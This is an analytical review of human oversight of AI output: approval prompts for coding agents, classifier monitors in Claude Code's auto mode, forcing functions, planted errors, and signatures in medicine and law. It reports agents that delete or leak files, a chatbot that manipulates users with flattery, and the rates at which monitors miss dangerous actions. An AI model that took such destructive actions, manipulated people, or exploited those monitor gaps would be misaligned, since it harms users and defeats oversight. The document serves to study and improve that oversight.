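The settings people choose are more informative. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" may have decided the command is safe, or may just want to dismiss the prompt. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

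Claude Code can also draw up a plan and wait for approval before it edits anything. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people look harder at plans, which may well be true. A plan usually comes once, before the work begins, while commands interrupt the work repeatedly, so a developer has less chance to get used to plans.

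Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while a raw one-line command gives them very little.

But users may reject plans more often than commands because plans need changing more often. A plan covers many decisions, any of which could be wrong, while a command may only list the files in a folder. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would reject them at the same rates as these users.

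Rejecting a plan also doesn't necessarily mean finding an error. In Claude Code, the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. xAI's *Plan mode* describes a similar screen in a rival agent, where the user can approve a plan or request changes. A developer who prefers two small files to one large one will reject a plan even if it would have worked. People who ask for a plan have often already decided they want to discuss the work.

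The contrast is therefore good evidence that people use the reject button when they have something to say, but weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous step in a plan. Testing that would require planting the same mistakes in plans and in commands, and experiments on reviewing plans come closer to this than usage figures do. A sound plan also doesn't guarantee sound commands, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

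### A command doesn't show its effects

Reading a command carefully doesn't always show what it will do. When an agent asks to run a project's setup script, the script could do almost anything, including deleting files, and the developer would have to open it and read it to find out.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approving each one. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information for a meaningful decision. A few reports fell into both groups. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who face a constant stream of prompts they can't evaluate eventually turn the prompts off.

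Some users in the reports approved damaging actions for a reason other than carelessness, so requiring them to read every word would have made little difference. The reports can't show how often approval prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt works.

Better information seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks the user for permission to send it to the auditor. The user can't see the problem in the request itself, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

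They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
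| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the fullest screens also refused more safe requests, but they were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. d′, a measure of that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the effect spelled out. Most of the improvement came from adding more facts. Spelling out the effect cut unsafe approvals by a further 8 points, but with only 20 people per screen, that difference could be chance.

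Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to read every one. They also took about half a minute per decision when shown the fullest screen. At that rate, a developer would need 55 minutes to get through 100 prompts, so better prompts would probably work only if there were far fewer of them.

### How developers describe their own decline

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, then surveyed a larger group using questions based on the interviews. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skimmed them, and 21 percent that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

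One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of a time-saving tool. A third said that when he had three hours to deliver some code, he read nothing, tested the result, and shipped it if it worked. Habit, the effort of reading, and deadlines all appear in these accounts, sometimes in the same one.

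The practitioners also said their care depended on the request. Just over three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. One remembered an agent asking to delete the computer's entire C drive. He was generally wary of deletions, and said he asks the agent to explain them and prefers to do them himself.

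These answers are hard to reconcile with the tester study, in which 86 percent of people approved a clearly dangerous command. People may well be more careful at work than in a test environment. But they can only look harder at a deletion request if they read enough to recognize it, and people who approve by reflex don't. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more than a third have become less careful, because the figure only counts those who admit it.

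Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in the future. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if many of those approvals came from tired people clicking through, these systems will learn preferences their users never had.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of actions, most of them fine. Because the decisions are routine, she starts making them quickly and automatically. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so over time she loses the skill needed to recognize a bad action. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when she has to step in.

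They also worry about a feedback loop. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train on it. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favor such output, and users will then check even less.

The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in the tester study fits the claim that attention fades within a session. The study can't support the claim about skills, because people don't lose programming skill that quickly. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation. They call the feedback loop potential and don't show that it has happened.

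Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorize an action within a plan already under way. They also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that a tired user won't read a better explanation either.

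Their remedies therefore include changes to the work as well as the screen. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the job without AI. Agents could finish a whole unit of work before asking for a single review. Companies could also plant known errors to find out who is still paying attention. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting errors in permission prompts need not be dangerous, since the software can change the text on the screen without changing what will run.

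### When software answers most of the prompts

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest automatic checks for whatever doesn't need human judgment. Anthropic has gone further and now uses an automatic check by default in Claude Code.

In auto mode, the agent can mostly read files and edit them within the project without any check. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. In Anthropic's original design, this model didn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. A fast, cautious first pass flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second pass rechecked everything the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4 percent. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,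 the software goes back to asking the user.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. If people caught 13.6 percent of them, as the testers did, about 86 would go ahead. If the check caught 89 percent, 11 would go ahead, and it would also block about 400 harmless actions, based on the false-alarm rate of its earlier version. The proportion of dangerous actions is invented, but the check's advantage over a tired reviewer is large. Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still misses 11 percent of dangerous actions.

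Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

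A careful user still has one advantage over the check, which is that she knows what she meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the earlier version, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The testers knew much less about what was intended because the projects weren't theirs, so an attentive owner could probably catch more than the six commands that only the testers caught. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on.

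Yan's experiment gives no sign that people pay more attention when software sends them fewer, more relevant prompts. In one group, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and left 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, a slightly smaller share than participants who judged all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so screening may have had little fatigue to prevent.

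People can also watch the agent and step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. That suggests they are still paying attention, though they may interrupt only because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the task.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished code changes from AI agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. They may have been checking less, but the agents may also have been writing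 better code, which the study didn't measure directly.

Zhong and colleagues propose a final review of what the agent did. Their experimental file system shows the user which files the agent altered, deleted or renamed, and holds back the changes until the user accepts or discards them. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether people read the list of files, which after a long session could contain hundreds that the user can accept with one click.

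## Which kinds of required engagement improve checking?

Because clicking a checkbox takes so little effort, some designers require reviewers to do something with the content first, such as commit to their own answer or find a planted mistake. These requirements, called cognitive forcing functions, involve very different tasks, so a good result for one is weak evidence that another works.

### Deciding before the AI answers

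In the best-known experiment on these gates, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI offered suggestions with short explanations, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove for a quarter of the meals.

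Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to complete one of three forcing steps first: choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI answer shown immediately | AI answer behind a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
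| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut overreliance by a quarter, from 64 to 48 percent. But people who had no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the steps reversed less than half of the drop in performance those suggestions caused.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57 versus 56 percent). If it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The averages allow a rough estimate of how much. With x as the share of right answers when the AI was right,

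0.56 = 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × x

gives x = 72 percent for people who saw the answer immediately. The same sum for the forcing steps gives about 67 percent. The five-point loss could be rounding or chance, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also describe the forcing steps as having reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

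If the estimate is right, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 21 percent of the AI's answers were wrong (5 divided by 24). Few hospitals would use a drafting tool with that error rate. However, a physician who distrusts a sound draft will usually just spend a few minutes rewriting it, whereas a participant who distrusted a sound suggestion often ended up with a wrong answer.

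In this experiment, average ratings of preference and trust did not differ significantly between the forcing steps and the simpler designs, although people often cite it as showing that users dislike the gates that work. Participants only rated the forcing steps as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says participants disliked the interventions. Another researcher quoted there expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems.

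The benefit also depended on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition" that Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredients right) from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But the two groups improved almost equally on the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but it mainly helped people high in need for cognition work out the whole answer.

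The experiment can't show which of the three steps works best, because their results did not differ significantly. It also had no group with a review checkbox. For AI drafts, the most interesting step is deciding before seeing the AI's answer, because the reviewer would not be primed by the draft and the check would be closer to the independent one that nurses in the Westbrook study almost never did. But requiring a physician to write her own reply before seeing the draft would remove her need for the draft.

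A lighter version might require the physician to write one line before opening the draft, such as how soon the patient needs to be seen. That might have helped with the child who had signs of ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment, since the physician would have had to judge the urgency before reading the draft's advice about stomach viruses. It probably wouldn't help with a misspelled drug name. The waiting step would take 20 minutes a day for a physician with 40 drafts, and she could spend that time looking at something else.

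### Asking questions about the draft

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing a review gate on AI-written text, because their control group only had to click a button labeled "Proceed." They hired 214 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, to review five AI drafts. The tasks included analyzing product reviews, tidying the minutes of a council meeting, and summarizing a news article.

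Each draft came with a plan listing the steps the AI proposed to follow. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One of these plans had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. Then they had to pass one of four gates:

- One group chose a step in the plan and named an assumption behind it, either by picking from a list or by writing their own.
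- Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group did both tasks.
- The control group clicked "Proceed."

The tasks had no right or wrong answers. Afterward, participants rated the draft again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors. They counted a participant who accepted a faulty draft as overreliant.

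In Ghosh and colleagues' study, no task differed significantly from the "Proceed" button in overreliance or in accuracy, which also covers the two error-free drafts. The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest, and the difference between those two was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results therefore don't establish that the assumptions task beat "Proceed," although most readers would infer this from the abstract, where Ghosh and colleagues write that the task "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load."

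The difference between the assumptions and what-if groups is probably less certain than it looks. Based on the reported effect sizes, the researchers seem to have treated 285 judgments by 95 people as if each had come from a different person. This understates the uncertainty, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

The lack of a significant difference from "Proceed" doesn't show that the tasks were useless, either. With 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, each judging three faulty drafts, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 16 points or more. It could easily have missed a worthwhile 10-point improvement.

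### A result that points both ways

In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues fit a statistical model of accuracy that allows for repeated judgments by the same person, differences between the drafts, and participants' thinking styles. This is the right way to handle the problem with the simpler tests. But the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy in this model, rather than the highest, which casts further doubt on the finding. The group's odds of a correct judgment are 0.45 times those of the "Proceed" group (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

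Taken literally, the low figure means the assumptions task made people significantly worse at reviewing. But Ghosh and colleagues call the adjusted results consistent with the raw ones and describe the figure as evidence that the task reduced mistakes.

The likeliest explanation is that they coded the outcome backwards when they fitted the model, so that "accuracy" really means the chance of a wrong judgment. The paper doesn't say so, but several of its results fit. The order of the four groups is exactly reversed. So is the pattern across drafts, since participants did worse on the faulty drafts in the raw data but better in the model. The model also has open-minded people doing worse, which would be surprising if it were true. (One result fits less well, because reversing the outcome would mean that people who enjoy thinking did slightly worse.)

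| Gate | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model, as published | Accuracy if the coding is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an assumption | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both tasks | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Click "Proceed" | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| Answer a what-if question | 4th | 58% | 42% |

If the coding is backwards, the odds of a correct judgment were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions task as with "Proceed." That would be stronger evidence for this kind of gate than anything in the raw comparisons. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same two groups, which is far from significant, and 0.06 for the much smaller gap between the assumptions group and the group that did both tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile under either coding.

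This experiment doesn't prove that naming assumptions works better than clicking a button, or that it backfires. The raw results suggest that naming assumptions may help somewhat and that the what-if question probably doesn't. The researchers could settle the main question quickly by checking their code.

The one significant advantage of the assumptions task over "Proceed" in the raw data was that more people changed their rating of the draft. This difference disappeared after adjustment, and a changed rating isn't necessarily a better one.

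The "Proceed" group also did far more than tick a box, since they had to rate the draft twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for doing it well. The experiment therefore tested whether an extra question improves a review that is already fairly demanding. A question might help more where reviewers would otherwise do nothing, or they might answer it as carelessly as the physicians in Riyadh filled in their override reasons.

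In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions task helped some of them start checking. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin. When the task sent him back to a particular step, he noticed that the AI had assumed it had information missing from the source document. Participants often returned to the source document while answering, including some who had paid it little attention before. A hospital would want this behavior, since a physician can't find a wrong dose without opening the chart. But another participant found the task "more annoying than helpful," and a researcher was watching the participants during the interviews.

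### Forcing steps that added nothing

In a less encouraging experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies using biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias in people's decisions, particularly among those low in need for cognition.

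The results may differ from those of the food experiment because people were less able to work out the answer themselves. Anyone who looked again at the photograph could see the bowl of rice that the AI had missed. A person judging whether a stranger will become violent may have nothing comparable to look at, so thinking longer won't necessarily expose a bad recommendation. By this reasoning, a forcing step on an AI draft would help the physician catch an error she can recognize from the patient's message, but not one she can find only in the chart, unless the step makes her open the chart.

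In a similar setting, changing the form of the AI's advice worked better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a description of the situation, their decisions remained unbiased.

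A drafted reply is more like a recommendation than a flag, because it already tells the patient what to do. A tool that only listed the relevant facts from the chart might not sway the physician's judgment, but she would then have to write the reply herself. People who trust their own judgment over bad advice may also trust it over good advice.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. A separate AI system watched the conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. Others got the same warning and had to write a response. Two other groups learned about manipulation beforehand, and one of them had to respond to what they learned.

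People who got no help followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. The warning alone reduced this to 53.7 percent, a statistically significant drop. Among people who saw the warning and also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the others. Each group had only 30 people, so the trial can't show that writing a response weakened the warning, but there is no sign that it strengthened it. Similarly, in the trial of warfarin and painkillers, requiring clinicians to answer an alert had no measurable effect beyond that of displaying it.

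The participants could also report manipulation, but 80 percent never did. The warning changed their choices but didn't lead them to report more. A reviewer can therefore resist a bad suggestion without being able to say what is wrong with it. That may be enough for choosing a hotel, but a physician has to identify a wrong dose before she can correct it.

### Telling people to verify

The simplest way to get people to check a machine is to tell them to. Psychologists have studied this in simulated cockpits. In one early comparison of flight tasks with and without a computer's help, student volunteers made the wrong move about 65 percent of the time when the computer gave them a false prompt, even though their flight instruments contradicted it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

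Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the computer, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not point it out. In a drafted reply to a patient, leaving in a doubled dose is like a commission error, and failing to notice that the draft omits advice to seek urgent care is like an omission error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether instructions or a second crew member would reduce these mistakes. Teaching people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

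The research also included paired studies of students and professional pilots, and an experiment that prompted people to verify the computer's instructions. Automation bias persisted among both students and pilots, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify. Because the pilots were experienced, this is more worrying for physicians than a result from students alone.

A review checkbox is weaker than that training because it reminds the physician to check but doesn't teach her how automated drafts go wrong. Even good training might mainly help her catch wrong statements, whereas omissions did the most damage in Biro's experiment. The result for crews is also a reason for caution if a hospital plans to have a colleague release each draft.

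Physicians reviewing drafts in an inbox may behave differently from people in a flight simulator. In the simulator, the instruments were already in view, so checking took only a glance, and people still followed the false prompt. A physician has to leave the draft and search the chart, which should make her less likely to check, but she also has more time than someone flying an aircraft.

### Planting errors in everyday work

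Besides measuring how well reviewers check, planted errors can give them a reason to keep looking. Airports have long used them this way. In a system called threat image projection, software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software shows that the weapon was fake; otherwise, it shows her what she missed.

The system shows screeners far more weapons than real passengers carry, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. It also gives screeners immediate feedback. It may cause more false alarms, because someone who expects a weapon will stop more harmless bags. It is also hard to prove that screeners then catch more real weapons, since no one knows how many they miss.

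A hospital would have to decide how hard the planted errors should be to spot, and this affects how people read. The earlier example from the cost model shows why. In that example, 2 percent of drafts contain real errors, and each one missed loses an hour. A full reading takes 1.5 minutes and catches 60 percent of errors, while a skim takes 20 seconds and catches 30 percent. Suppose the hospital plants errors in another 5 percent of drafts, and missing one also loses the physician an hour. If the planted errors are obvious, a skim catches 90 percent of them and a full reading catches them all. The table shows how many minutes each approach saves per draft, after subtracting the time it takes.

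| Planted errors | Skim | Full reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | −0.78 |
| As subtle as real ones | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Obvious | 2.73 | 2.22 |

When planted errors are subtle, a full reading is the best choice by a small margin, but when they are obvious, skimming is best because it finds nearly all of them. A hospital that planted only absurd mistakes would therefore train its physicians to look for that kind. The numbers behind this comparison are invented, but the problem is general because people will adjust their effort to the errors that get them into trouble.

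### How Draft One uses these ideas

*Reporting Live* describes the errors that Draft One can plant in police reports as obvious. The feature is optional, so many officers who use Draft One may never see a planted error. Public data on how many agencies have turned it on is hard to find.

The required fill-ins are more common because Draft One always inserts them, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). Axon says the fill-ins and the sign-off ensure that each report is reviewed. The City of Boulder acknowledges that the drafts can contain mistakes and presents the sign-off as a way to reduce that risk.

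Unlike a checkbox, a fill-in makes the officer supply something from memory. But the software can insert one only where it detects that information is missing. The ACLU warns that speech recognition can mistranscribe garbled audio or make things up, and that the language model may then build on the mistake. If the software transcribes "he had a gum wrapper" as "he had a gun," the draft will contain a complete, fluent sentence with no blank beside it. The fill-ins could even draw the officer's attention away from that sentence by suggesting that only the blanks need work.

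The ACLU calls these features "purported safeguards" and asks how many errors will get past officers and lead to injustices. Nobody outside the company can easily answer that, because the EFF found that Draft One keeps no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer added. Without that record, a police chief can't tell whether officers change their drafts, let alone how often they correct errors. The hospitals in the earlier studies could compare drafts with the final messages.

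Axon could address this by saving the original drafts. An agency could then plant a few realistic errors and count how many its officers removed. A defense lawyer could also use a saved draft to question an officer about what he changed, so police may resist saving drafts even if other people want them saved for that reason.

### Making the check cheaper

All of these gates require more effort from the reviewer. The other approach is to make checking easier, for instance by linking each sentence in a draft to the line in the chart that supports it.

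The most relevant trials tested explanations instead of links. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, and that forcing steps are one way to change the effort. They ran five studies with 731 participants in total. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations in those studies reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. By the same reasoning, a link that opened a patient's medication list at the right line would save a physician work, while a note saying "based on the patient's medication list" would still leave her to find the list and search it.

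An experiment on correcting text suggests that giving reviewers a full explanation works better than withholding part of it to make them think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 210 people to correct spelling and grammar in short passages. The AI suggested corrections with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial explanation that left the reader to work out the rest. In another version, 264 people had to find the shortest path through a network. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

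Spelling and grammar corrections are easy to check because an explanation of the rule contains everything the reader needs, but an explanation of a dose is only as reliable as the record it is based on. Buçinca and colleagues note evidence that people sometimes take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining what it says. A physician could likewise trust a draft more because it links to sources, even if she never opens them. A hospital testing links should therefore plant errors in the linked sentences and count how many errors physicians catch, as well as how many links they click.

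Marking uncertain passages would also make checking easier, by showing the physician where to look. One of the simpler designs in the food experiment had a similar feature, a line of text that gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure of a suggestion. People who saw this did not do significantly better than people who got only the explanation.

That result is discouraging, but a percentage attached to a whole suggestion is cruder than a highlight on a doubtful sentence, which shows the physician which fact to look up. How much highlighting helps will depend on whether the software assigns low confidence to the sentences that are wrong. If it highlighted half of the wrong doses and physicians checked only the highlighted sentences, they would miss the other half.

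## Does signing for a draft make people check it more carefully?

A signature gives a reviewer something to lose if she checks a draft badly but, unlike a forcing step, doesn't add to her work. The best argument for a review checkbox is that it attaches a physician's name to the message. Even if ticking the box prompts no reading at that moment, a physician who expects to answer for a wrong dose has a reason to look for one. In the cost model, the signature raises L.

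Signing for a draft could plausibly make people check it more carefully, since clinicians prescribed fewer antibiotics when colleagues could read their reasons. But experiments on accountability suggest that the effect depends heavily on what people expect to answer for and how sure they are that someone will ask.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students carried out simulated flight tasks with a fallible computer aid, as in the cockpit studies described earlier. The researchers led some of the students to expect that they would have to justify their performance afterward. Some of these students expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others expected to justify their response times or their skill at a separate tracking task.

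In one experiment, students who expected to answer for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't help. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins counts the experiment among several in which accountability improved performance, but notes that most accountability research is about people dealing with other people.

A hospital that tracks how quickly its physicians clear their inboxes already holds them accountable for speed, and that pressure competes with any accountability for accuracy that a checkbox adds.

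Unlike people who sign routinely, the students also knew they would be questioned whether or not anything went wrong. A physician who ticks a review box will hear about it only if an error gets through and someone traces it to her, and after a few hundred ticks without a problem she may reasonably expect never to hear anything. The students also took part only once, so they had no time to get used to being accountable.

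The physician's name is on the reply with or without the checkbox, so the checkbox may add very little accountability.

A study of professional pilots points the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, whichever group they had been in. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Still, a physician signing a reply is more like a pilot than like a student volunteer, because physicians and pilots are already responsible for their work.

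It may also matter when people learn they will have to explain themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a criminal case in different orders. Most gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their conclusions did not, but telling people only after they had read the evidence made no difference. A checkbox sits below the draft, so the physician reaches it after forming her opinion, although by her second draft she knows it is coming.

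In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before answering, instead of at the end. The same researchers and two others tried again in 2020 with many more people and found no effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after outside researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. The 2012 finding is therefore not a good reason to put the signature at the top. Its failure isn't evidence against signatures in general, because the finding was only about where people sign.

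### Lawyers who signed for cases that don't exist

Courts provide a much larger test outside the laboratory. A lawyer has to sign every paper she files in an American federal court, and under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. If signing makes people check, it should do so here, because she can lose money or her license and her opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. An invented case in an AI draft is also one of the easiest errors to catch, because anyone who looks it up will fail to find it.

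Some judges ask for more than the usual signature. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements that lawyers disclose AI use. Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of what courts held. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it.

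Courts are still dealing with invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that address them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI systems, cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these, and lawyers were involved in 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

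Most of these lawyers paid nothing, as far as the database shows. It gives a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000, and records a professional sanction in 116. Some courts have imposed much heavier penalties, as these cases show.

| Case | What went wrong | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, 2023 | Two lawyers avoided finding out the truth, then misled the court | $5,000 |
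| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, 2025 and 2026 | A correction deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204, the largest American figure involving a lawyer |
| Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, 2025 | The filing had one invented case and three misrepresented ones | Disqualification, a payment, and an audit of all past filings |
| Fletcher v. Experian, 2026 | The lawyer was not forthcoming when questioned | $2,500 |
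| Lnu v. Blanche, 2026 | The lawyers did not disclose their AI use when they corrected the filing | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

In Fletcher and Lnu, the judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. Courts have good reasons to reward candor, but doing so weakens the incentive to check, because a lawyer who skips the check and confesses promptly has less to lose than these headline penalties suggest.

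Some lawyers did not check properly even after a clear warning. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained more than 200 of its staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. The cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have caught the problem. He knew by then that a judge was watching, but he still made the quickest edit that seemed to answer the complaint.

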